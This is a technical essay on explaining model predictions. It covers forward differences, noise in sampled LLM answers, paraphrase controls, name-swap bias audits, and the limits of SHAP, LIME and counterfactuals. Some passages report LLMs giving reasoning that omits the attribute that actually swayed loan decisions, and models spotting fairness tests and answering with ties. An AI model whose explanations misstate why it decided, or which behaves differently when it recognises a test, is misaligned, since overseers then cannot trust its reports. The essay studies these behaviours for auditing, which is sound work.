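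Removing a whole sentence distorts a text less than removing words. In *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, Rychener et al. (2020) measured the distance between altered and normal texts in a language model's numerical representations. The distance was 4.1 after removing a sentence and 8.6 after removing words. If the sentence also contains other facts, it is better to rewrite it so that it reads normally without the fact in question, as the crowdworkers did with the restaurant reviews.

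### Noise from sampled answers

A random forest returns the same number every time, but a language model usually draws its answer at random from the probabilities it has computed. An analyst who sees only the answers has to estimate P by asking many times. With n answers per prompt, the standard error of the difference is

√[P₀(1 − P₀)/n + P₁(1 − P₁)/n]

where P₀ and P₁ are the probabilities for the original and the edited prompt. If both are near one half and n is 100, the standard error is about 7 percentage points and the 95 percent interval is about ±14. Nobody could tell a 5-point effect from chance with so few answers. GPT-3.5's 44-point difference in the nursing example is about seven standard errors, so there 100 trials were plenty.

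Sampling more answers narrows the interval slowly. Narrowing it to ±5 points takes about 770 answers per prompt, and a true 5-point effect would still be significant only half the time. To detect it 80 percent of the time, the analyst needs nearly 1,600 answers per prompt. The analyst can sample fewer if the answer of interest is rare, since the standard error with 100 answers per prompt is only about 3 points when both probabilities are near 5 percent.

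Some analysts try to avoid the noise by setting the temperature, which controls how random the draws are, to zero. The model then picks the most probable token every time. This replaces a smooth probability with a jump at one half, much like a decision tree with a single split. If an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.55 to 0.45, the answer changes to "no". If it lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.55, the answer stays "yes", even though the change in probability is four times as large. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises against changing the temperature to reduce noise.

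A temperature of zero doesn't remove all the randomness either. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial services still give varying replies at this setting. According to *GYROval* (2026), the lab sent the same prompt to a large open model 1,000 times and got 80 different replies. The variation disappeared once the lab made the calculation independent of how the server groups requests.

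Reading the probabilities directly is better where the software provides them. A single run per prompt is then enough for a one-word answer, and the analyst can also see shifts too small to change the answer. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) describes an audit in which prompts designed to trigger cognitive biases shifted the probabilities without changing the chosen answers.

Many current models don't provide output probabilities. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) notes that Claude doesn't, and *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message showing that they are unavailable for reasoning models. These models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the probability of the final word depends on those steps. Even with access to the probabilities, the analyst would therefore have to average over several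 runs.

An analyst who runs the model on their own computer can use the same random numbers for both prompts. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) does this to compare two models, but it also works for two prompts. Suppose the model answers "yes" whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below P. If P is 0.50 for one prompt and 0.55 for the other, the answers differ only when the number falls between these values, which happens 5 percent of the time. For 100 pairs, sharing the random numbers lowers the standard error of the difference from 7.1 to 2.2 percentage points. The gain is probably smaller for long replies, because the two texts diverge after the first token that differs.

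### Edits that should make no difference

Even an exact difference in probabilities may have little to do with the changed fact, because language models also respond to wording. To measure the effect of wording, the analyst makes a control edit, which rewords the prompt without changing any fact that should matter, and compares its effect with that of the real edit.

Yang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, 919 medical exam questions that describe a patient. Swapping the patient's gender changed the model's answer to 14.9 percent of the questions, while paraphrasing one sentence changed its answer to 14.1 percent, about seven fewer questions. Without the paraphrases for comparison, the 14.9 percent would look like strong evidence that the model is sensitive to gender.

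A control paraphrase should change about as much text as the edit it is compared with. For one smaller model and one question about treatment, paraphrases that altered 5 percent of the tokens changed the answer in 6 percent of cases, and those that altered 60 percent changed it in 14 percent. Yang and colleagues therefore matched each paraphrase to the length of the edit. They then repeated an earlier study in which two Llama models answered questions about 100 patients after edits to gender or writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests showed a larger effect than the matched paraphrase, all for the edit that added exclamations and words like "really". When compared with sampling noise alone, the edits had a larger effect in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but in 12 of those 14 the effect did not exceed that of the paraphrases.

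Counting changed answers ignores their direction. Suppose a gender edit turns 15 answers out of 100 from "yes" to "no", while a paraphrase turns 8 from "yes" to "no" and 7 from "no" to "yes". Both change 15 answers, but the gender edit lowers the share of "yes" by 15 points and the paraphrase lowers it by only 1. Yang and colleagues recommend a separate test when there is reason to expect a change in a particular direction. They used one on a model that had to decide whether the subject of each of 4,472 short biographies was a professor or a nurse. Changing the person to a woman lowered the log odds of "professor" by about 0.5. This edit rarely changed the answer, because the log odds were usually far from zero.

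Paraphrases are not a perfect control, since rewording a medical history can change its emphasis. When that happens, a real effect has to be larger to stand out, so a null result doesn't prove that the fact has no influence. It also helps to check that the test can find an effect at all. When Yang and colleagues swapped the gender and asked whether the patient was male, the answer changed in 87 percent of cases for one model and 96 percent for the other.

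For a single prompt, an analyst can write perhaps twenty paraphrases and measure how far each one moves the probability. If the paraphrases typically move it by 6 points, a 5-point effect from the real edit is unremarkable, and sampling more answers won't change that. When averaging over many prompts, the analyst shouldn't count paraphrases of the same prompt as independent cases. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions for this reason, and cites a finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small.

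### Comparing effects with the reasons a model gives

Language models can also explain their answers in words, and editing the text is one way to check those explanations. In the nursing example, GPT-3.5's explanations often cited age and skills but never gender, even though swapping the genders reversed the model's preference.

Matton and colleagues turned this comparison into a score. For each fact in a question, they measured how much editing it changed the model's answers and how often the model's explanations cited it. The score is the correlation between the two. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man who are helping at a bake sale, and asks which of them is incompetent. One possible answer is that the text doesn't say. The results for GPT-4o were:

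| Fact in the question | Effect of editing it | Explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| What the two men were doing | 0.03 | 100% |
| The event they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0% |
| Which man was rich | 0.64 | 0% |

The effect is a distance between two sets of answer probabilities, so unlike a forward difference it has no sign. The correlation over these three facts is −0.5. Matton and colleagues report −0.34, with a 90 percent interval from −0.92 to 0.28. Their figure differs because their estimate also draws on the other questions. They had only 50 answers per prompt, which can mean a standard error of 10 percentage points, so they assumed that edits to similar facts have effects of similar size. This reduces the noise, but it also pulls the estimates for unusual questions towards those for the rest.

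With the original question, GPT-4o nearly always answered that it couldn't tell, and its explanations cited the ambiguity. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, it often chose the man who was asking for help, even though the question was no less ambiguous. Matton and colleagues think that safety training made the model decline when the text mentioned social status. An analyst who only swapped the two men's wealth could have missed this effect.

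Across 30 such questions, the average score was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. The intervals overlap so much that the order of the three models could be due to chance.

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for the same mismatch on a larger scale. They collected one answer per version of each application and used up to 2,500 applications to average out the noise. Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher when a sentence in the application gave a minority religion instead of a majority one. When the decision differed between the two versions, the model's reasoning cited religion only 12.4 percent of the time. In one pair, the reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious obstacle in one reply and as acceptable in the other. The researchers also gave a model secret instructions to favour or disfavour certain applicants,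 and their method found 85 percent of these biases.

### Swapping names in job applications

Economists have long sent employers pairs of fictitious CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 24,024 such pairs to each of 14 language models. One CV in each pair had a name common among white Americans and the other a name common among Black Americans. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to offering the applicant a phone interview.

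GPT-3.5 accepted only the white-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the Black-sounding name in 443. The average difference is

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

in favour of white-sounding names. Every later model had either no clear gap or a gap in favour of Black-sounding names. The largest was 3.01 points, for a small Llama model. That model gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, and the average implies that about 1,460 of these favoured the white-sounding name, so opposite effects partly cancel here too.

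Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. Across 40,726 requests, none of the 36 comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, candidates with Black-sounding names scored 0.047 points higher on a scale from 1 to 5 (interval 0.002 to 0.092), so they may still have a small advantage.

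The design of the test affected the rankings about as much as the names did. When the models ranked four applicants, the one listed first gained 0.11 places, at least as much as any group gained from its names. The models always declared a tie when the applications differed only in name, only in a hobby or only in neighbourhood, and when asked, they usually described such prompts as fairness tests. To get a usable ranking, Vohra and Ravikiran had to hide the names among applications of varying quality. A forward difference avoids the side-by-side comparison because each version goes into a separate prompt.

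Comparing names on the same application also avoids a mistake that Vohra and Ravikiran found in their own data. When they reworded the instructions for a subset of the hiring applications, Black-sounding names appeared to score 0.32 points lower, but those names happened to be on weaker applications in that subset. When they compared names on the same applications, the effect of the rewording shrank to 0.01.

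## Comparing forward differences with other local explanations

Suppose a model predicts a 12 percent risk of a heart attack for a patient, and the average prediction is 7 percent. The patient might ask why their risk is above average, how it would change if their blood pressure fell by 10 mmHg, or what would bring it below 10 percent. A forward difference answers the question about blood pressure. SHAP and Integrated Gradients explain the gap between the prediction and the average or some other reference point, and counterfactual explanations find changes that would bring the prediction to a target. LIME estimates slopes, so it is the most similar to a forward difference. People use all of these methods to judge what a change would do, even though most of them calculate something else.

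### What each method calculates

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, divides the gap between one prediction and the average prediction over a baseline, usually the training data. Let v(J) be the average prediction when the features in a group J have the values of the explained case and the others take their values from the baseline:

v(J) = E[f(x_J, X_-J)]

With d features, the SHAP value of feature j is

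φ_j = Σ |J|!·(d − |J| − 1)!/d! · [v(J with j) − v(J)]

where the sum runs over every group J that doesn't contain j. This is the Shapley value again, but here the features move from the baseline to the observed case, not from the observed case to a changed one.

Integrated Gradients usually has a single baseline case b, such as a black image, and integrates the slopes along the straight line from b to x:

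IG_j = (x_j − b_j) · ∫₀¹ f′_j(b + t·(x − b)) dt

LIME generates artificial cases, runs the model on them, gives more weight to those near the observed case, and fits a linear model to the results. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the observed case that produces a chosen outcome.

For f(x) = x² at x = −0.9, with a baseline spread evenly from −1 to 1, the prediction is 0.81 and the average prediction is 0.33.

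| Method | What the number means | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forward difference, step 0.2 | Change in the prediction after the step | −0.32 |
| Derivative effect | Slope at the observed point | −1.8 |
| SHAP | Gap to the average prediction | +0.48 |
| Integrated Gradients from 0 | Gap to the prediction at 0 | +0.81 |
| LIME, very narrow neighbourhood | Slope of a line fitted nearby | about −1.8 |
| Counterfactual for an output of 0.64 | Smallest change that reaches it | +0.1 |

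All six numbers are correct, but a reader who takes the SHAP value of +0.48 to mean that raising x raises the prediction gets the direction wrong.

The same mistake is possible with a linear model. Suppose a model adds 0.5 percentage points of risk per year of age, and the average patient is 60. A 50-year-old gets a SHAP value of −5 points for age because they are ten years younger than average, but one more year would still raise their predicted risk by 0.5 points. The reader can recover this 0.5-point increase by dividing −5 points by −10 years, but this conversion doesn't work for other models.

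If a model has no interactions, subtracting a feature's SHAP value before a change from its SHAP value after the change gives the forward difference. For x², the SHAP value is 0.48 at the original feature value and 0.16 at −0.7, so the forward difference is 0.16 − 0.48 = −0.32. Running the model twice gives the same result with less work. When features interact, part of the change in the prediction is also included in the SHAP values of features that didn't change.

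### A zero for the only feature that can change the prediction

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two yes-or-no features. If x₁ = 1, the prediction is 1 whatever x₂ is. If x₁ = 0, the prediction is −0.5 when x₂ = 0 and 1.5 when x₂ = 1. The case to explain is (1, 1), and all four combinations are equally common in the baseline.

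| Feature | SHAP value | Change in the prediction if the feature becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | +0.5 |
| x₂ | +0.25 | 0 |

The SHAP value of x₁ is zero because two contributions cancel. Setting x₁ to 1 first raises the average prediction from 0.75 to 1, while setting it after x₂ lowers the average from 1.25 to 1. The SHAP value of x₂ comes from cases where x₁ is still unknown. Together the two SHAP values account for the 0.25 gap between this prediction and the average, as they should, but they don't show which feature to change.

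Létoffé and colleagues call such scores misleading and construct continuous models with the same problem. They propose replacing v(J) with a test of whether fixing the features in J guarantees the prediction. A feature then scores zero exactly when it belongs to no minimal set that guarantees the prediction. They compared the top-ranked features under the two kinds of score on eleven data sets. The average overlap (from 0 for none to 1) ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small data set of iris flowers. They conclude that the rankings are essentially unrelated, which seems too strong given the iris result and an average of about 0.7 on another data set. The replacement scores also have no direction or units, so the patient couldn't learn from them what lower blood pressure does either.

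### Why no reading of the attribution is safe

One could hope that these examples are freaks, or that a cleverer reading of the SHAP value would give the right answer. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that no reading works for every model once the class of possible models is moderately rich. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

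- Completeness: the attributions add up to f(x) minus the average prediction over the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP, in its usual form, has both. So does Integrated Gradients under mild smoothness conditions.

The theorem imagines a user who wants to know how the prediction behaves when feature j moves by up to δ in either direction. The user has two candidate behaviours in mind, such as rising and falling, and sees only the attribution. They may know the observed point and the baseline, and may use any decision rule, including a random one. Specificity is the rule's chance of being right when the prediction rises, and sensitivity is its chance of being right when it falls, each for the worst-case model. The theorem says

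specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip gets ½ + ½, and always answering "rises" gets 1 + 0, so no rule can beat guessing.

This assumes that the baseline includes at least one value of the feature outside the range the user is asking about, and a single training case is enough for that. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes models that behave in either of the two ways near x and continue in straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models don't.

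The proof works by changing the model where the user isn't looking. Keep f(x) = x² up to x = −0.7, and from there continue to x = 1 in a straight line with slope b. With only one feature, completeness forces the attribution at −0.9 to be 0.81 minus the average prediction, which works out as

φ = 0.284 − 0.7225·b

| Slope b beyond −0.7 | Attribution at −0.9 | Forward difference for a step of 0.2 |
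|---|---|---|
| −0.99 | +1 | −0.32 |
| 0.39 | 0 | −0.32 |
| 1.78 | −1 | −0.32 |

The same local behaviour is compatible with any attribution. Models that behave differently locally can also share an attribution. For example, a model that rises by 0.32 between −0.9 and −0.7 and then falls linearly with slope −1.053 has an attribution of +0.48, the same as x², so someone who sees only +0.48 can't tell which of the two models they have. For several features, linearity allows the same construction one feature at a time.

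Bilodeau and colleagues show that this matters in practice by citing a cancer-trial study that took Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. The theorem implies that a value near zero does not guarantee the absence of an effect.

Because a worst-case guarantee is demanding, Bilodeau and colleagues also studied how a simple family of models behaves on average. One example is f(x) = ax² − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution and a baseline where x averages 0 and x² averages 0.6. The slope is 2a − 1 and the attribution is 0.4a − 1, so their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens 30 percent of the time. They proved that across the whole family, which allows other powers of x and other baselines, the attribution gives the wrong sign for the slope between 25 and 50 percent of the time.

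### Tests on trained networks

Networks trained on real data could still be better behaved than the theorem's examples. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tables of data (wine origin, credit approval, chess, the location of proteins in bacteria and the age of abalone) and three collections of images. They trained ten networks on each data set and picked 20 test cases. For each case, they changed one feature at a time to 20 values within 10 percent of the feature's range above or below its original value. These runs gave them the true answers to two questions: whether raising the feature raises the prediction on average, and whether the prediction is unusually sensitive to the feature.

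They then tried to guess the direction by checking whether the attribution exceeded a threshold, and the sensitivity by checking whether its absolute value did. They used 40 thresholds and plotted the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms.

| Method | Tables | Images |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP and Integrated Gradients | Near guessing in almost all tests | Near guessing |
| Slopes, SmoothGrad and LIME | Much better than guessing on some tasks, no better on others | Near guessing |

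The networks performed well, with accuracies between 80 and 100 percent on the four classification datasets. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tabular data are often simple enough that a slope remains accurate over a tenth of a feature's range.

The direction test puts SHAP at an unnecessary disadvantage. In a linear model, the SHAP value is the coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its mean, so its sign is the opposite of the coefficient's whenever the value is below the mean. A rule that uses only the attribution will therefore do about as badly as guessing, even though a user who also knows the mean could work out the right answer. This probably also explains why Integrated Gradients generally did better with every feature's minimum as the baseline than with its mean. No value is below the minimum, so in a linear model the sign is never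 wrong. The experiments are good evidence against reading the sign as the direction of a feature's effect, as many people do, but weaker evidence about how much a careful user could learn from SHAP on these networks.

### Running the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues' own suggestion is to define the question precisely and then run the model enough times to answer it. They work this out for the question of whether a prediction responds to a feature anywhere within a range of width δ. The user draws n random values from the range and concludes that the model responds if any of them raises the prediction. There are no false alarms. If the prediction can't change faster than L per unit, the chance of detecting a response of size ε is

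1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For L = 1, a range of 5 percent and a response of 1 percent, five runs give a 92 percent chance. Several features at once require many more runs, because the fraction 2ε/(Lδ) is then raised to the power of the number of features. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a 90 percent chance requires roughly 20,000 runs.

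Even that estimate is optimistic, because the formula assumes that the values to which the model responds lie well inside the range. If the response peaks at the edge, half of those values fall outside. With ten features and a peak in the corner, only one part in 1,024 remains inside, and the same search takes about 22 million runs. The user also has to know L, which can't be read directly from a black-box model and doesn't exist for a model whose output jumps, such as a random forest.

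Subtracting the original prediction from the output of each of these runs gives a forward difference, so the method amounts to a scan over random steps. It needs many runs because the user doesn't know which step matters. A user who already knows the step needs only two runs and no assumption about L.

### What a result reveals about other cases

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) instead call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other cases that the original prediction alone would allow. Whether an explanation does this depends on what the user already knows about the model.

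| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | All differentiable functions | Functions whose slope is bounded and changes at a limited rate |
| SHAP | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Some case with a different outcome | Trees of any depth, continuous functions | Trees of limited depth |
| The nearest case with a different outcome | – | All of these |

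A deep tree can give every case in a sample its own tiny leaf, so its predictions for the sample can be anything without affecting the SHAP values of the explained case. Collecting more explanations doesn't determine those predictions either, as long as the number of explanations is finite.

By the same argument, a forward difference isn't informative for deep trees. It reveals the prediction at the changed point but doesn't limit the prediction for any other case, because a deep enough tree can match both known predictions and give any value elsewhere. With some knowledge of the model, a forward difference can limit other predictions. For example, if predicted risk can't change by more than one percentage point per year of age, and the prediction for age 70 is 11 percent, then the prediction for age 68 must be between 9 and 13 percent. Günther and colleagues prove a result of this kind for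 counterfactual explanations that come with the model's score.

In this respect a forward difference is no better than SHAP. Its advantage is that the changed point is usually the case the user wanted to know about. Günther and colleagues think uninformative explanations can still help people explore data or debug code, but they worry about doctors who read SHAP values as a guide to what would happen to a patient if someone acted on a feature.

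Forward differences also share SHAP's instability when analysts retrain a model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers two correlated features that contribute equally to the outcome. For every model that ranks one feature higher, there is an equally accurate model that ranks the other higher, and in simulations the order flipped between models nearly half the time. The two features' forward differences are also swapped between the models in each pair.

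### LIME and the width of the neighbourhood

LIME gives a slope, so it looks like an answer to the question about change. The answer depends heavily on the kernel width, which sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. For x² at −0.9, suppose LIME draws cases evenly between −1 and 1 and counts only those within a distance w, all equally. The fitted slope is then exactly the sum of the two ends of the interval it uses:

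| Width w | Interval used | Slope | Implied change for a step of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1 to −0.8 | −1.8 | −0.36 |
| 0.5 | −1 to −0.4 | −1.4 | −0.28 |
| 1 | −1 to 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.18 |
| 1.9 | −1 to 1 | 0 | 0 |

The true change is −0.32. LIME's usual kernel fades gradually instead of stopping at w, but the effect is the same. Scholbeck and colleagues show an example where the prediction falls as the feature rises, but LIME estimates either no effect or a positive one with kernel widths of 0.75 and 2.

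The user also has to choose a measure of distance and, in the usual version, how strongly to push small coefficients to zero. The artificial cases are generated randomly, so two runs can give different slopes even with all these settings fixed. Researchers have proposed significance tests to deal with this.

A forward difference depends just as much on its step, as its changes of sign on the sine curve showed. Scholbeck and colleagues argue that people can at least understand the choice of step. A doctor can interpret ten more years of age but not a kernel width of 0.75. They also argue that a user of forward differences starts with a particular change in mind, while a user of LIME starts with a case and wants a simple summary of how the model behaves around it. For someone without a particular change in mind, LIME may be the more natural tool, provided they try several kernel widths.

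### Counterfactual explanations as the reverse problem

For a forward difference, the user supplies the step and the model supplies the outcome. For a counterfactual explanation, the user supplies the outcome and a search supplies the step:

find the smallest v for which f(x + v) gives the wanted result

Finding the smallest change requires a way to compare changes in different features. The loan applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 has a score, salary + 5 × savings, that is $25,000 too low. If a dollar of salary counts the same as a dollar of savings, the smallest change adds $962 to the salary and $4,808 to the savings. If the search first divides each feature by its standard deviation, say $20,000 for salary and $2,000 for savings, the smallest change adds $20,000 to the salary and $1,000 to the savings. Both changes raise the score by $25,000, but an applicant would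 find them very different as advice.

Günther and colleagues' table shows another reason the word "smallest" matters. If a change really is the smallest that alters the outcome, every case closer to the observed one must have the original outcome. Practical search methods can't guarantee this, because they only find some nearby case with the other outcome. Running the model once more does confirm that a proposed change works, and subtracting the original prediction from the new one gives the change's forward difference.

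A change that alters a model's prediction isn't necessarily one that a person could make. Luzio tested recommendations from several methods on home-equity loan data, undoing every change that an applicant couldn't make, such as having opened an account years earlier. For NICE, a method that borrows values from similar recorded cases, the share of applicants with a working recommendation fell from 98 to 37 percent. NICE changes few features, so undoing one change often stops the recommendation from working. Luzio's own method changes more features, and its share fell from 97 to 65 percent when it accounted for feasibility in choosing a case to imitate.

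### Shares and single changes side by side

Across 2,060 comparisons, the shares from Luzio's tree-by-tree division reproduced the gap between two cases with no more than rounding error. Beside each share, Luzio also lists the shift from changing that feature alone, which is a forward difference. For the rejected loan applicant from the earlier example, the two columns, in log odds, are:

| Change | Share of the gap | Shift from this change alone |
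|---|---|---|
| Share of available credit in use, 81 to 0 percent | 2.260 | 1.110 |
| Average age of accounts, 38 to 74 months | 0.182 | 0.291 |
| Age of oldest account, 85 to 160 months | 0.197 | 0.081 |
| Instalment loans with a balance, 1 to 2 | 0.050 | 0.029 |
| Balance on instalment loans, missing to 84 percent | 0.045 | 0.013 |

A share can be larger or smaller than the effect of making the change alone, and the two account ages swap places in the ranking.

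The mismatch in the top row is large enough to mislead a reader about the decision. The applicant's score is 0.151 and the bank's threshold is 0.50. Someone who read the share of 2.260 as an effect would expect paying off the credit to raise the score to 0.63, enough for approval. The shift of 1.110 raises it only to 0.35, and the model still rejects the application.

### What attributions do better

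SHAP values can explain why a patient's risk is 12 percent when the average is 7, because they add up to the five-point difference. An auditor who has to account for a whole score, or a bank that wants to list the main reasons for it, needs that property. Forward differences can't explain the gap. An analyst could compute one for every feature, but they wouldn't add up to the five points, and without a particular change in mind, the analyst would have no obvious step to use.

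Changing one feature at a time can also miss features that stand in for each other, like income and savings in the lending model that uses whichever is higher. Attributions give each of them some credit.

Changing the baseline connects the two approaches. If the observed case is the only baseline case and the changed case is the one being explained, completeness requires the attributions to add up to the forward difference. If only one feature changed, that feature receives the whole difference. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) builds on this idea. It notes that SHAP normally explains a prediction relative to a background distribution, and proposes dividing the change from one case to another instead.

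When an attribution is confusing, it is often because nobody stated the baseline. For example, "age contributes −5 points" is hard to use without the words "compared with the average patient, who is 60." Sarpong and Commey argue that attributions are meaningful only relative to assumptions such as the baseline, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions.

### How people use explanations of a change

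An exact explanation is of little use if people can't apply it. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, tested whether people could apply explanations, using 127 participants and a simulated app that judged whether someone had drunk too much to drive. The app used the number of drinks, the duration of drinking, body weight, gender, and whether the stomach was full or empty. Participants guessed the app's verdict for 40 people and saw the correct verdict after each guess. One group also saw counterfactual explanations, such as that John would have been under the limit with three units instead of four. Another group saw causal explanations, such as that John was over the limit because he drank four units. The rest saw no explanation. Everyone then guessed the verdicts for 40 new people without help.

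| Group | Correct answers | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal explanation | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Verdict only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Counterfactual explanations helped people slightly more than the verdict alone. Their lead of 2.2 percentage points over causal explanations could be due to chance, but people clearly liked and trusted them more. How much people like an explanation is therefore a poor guide to how much they learn from it.

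Participants did better on gender and stomach fullness than on weight and duration, and they improved between the two rounds only on those two categories. This happened in all three groups, so the explanations didn't cause it. Categories may be easier to think about, but Warren and colleagues also suggest the simpler reason that people had far less to learn about these two. Gender and stomach fullness had two possible values each, while weight had 36 and duration had 60.

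The explanations in this study told people when the verdict would flip but gave no amounts. A typical forward difference, such as a 3 percentage point increase in risk for a 10 mmHg increase in blood pressure, is harder to interpret, and readers may be tempted to halve it for a 5 mmHg increase. The study didn't test whether people make that mistake.
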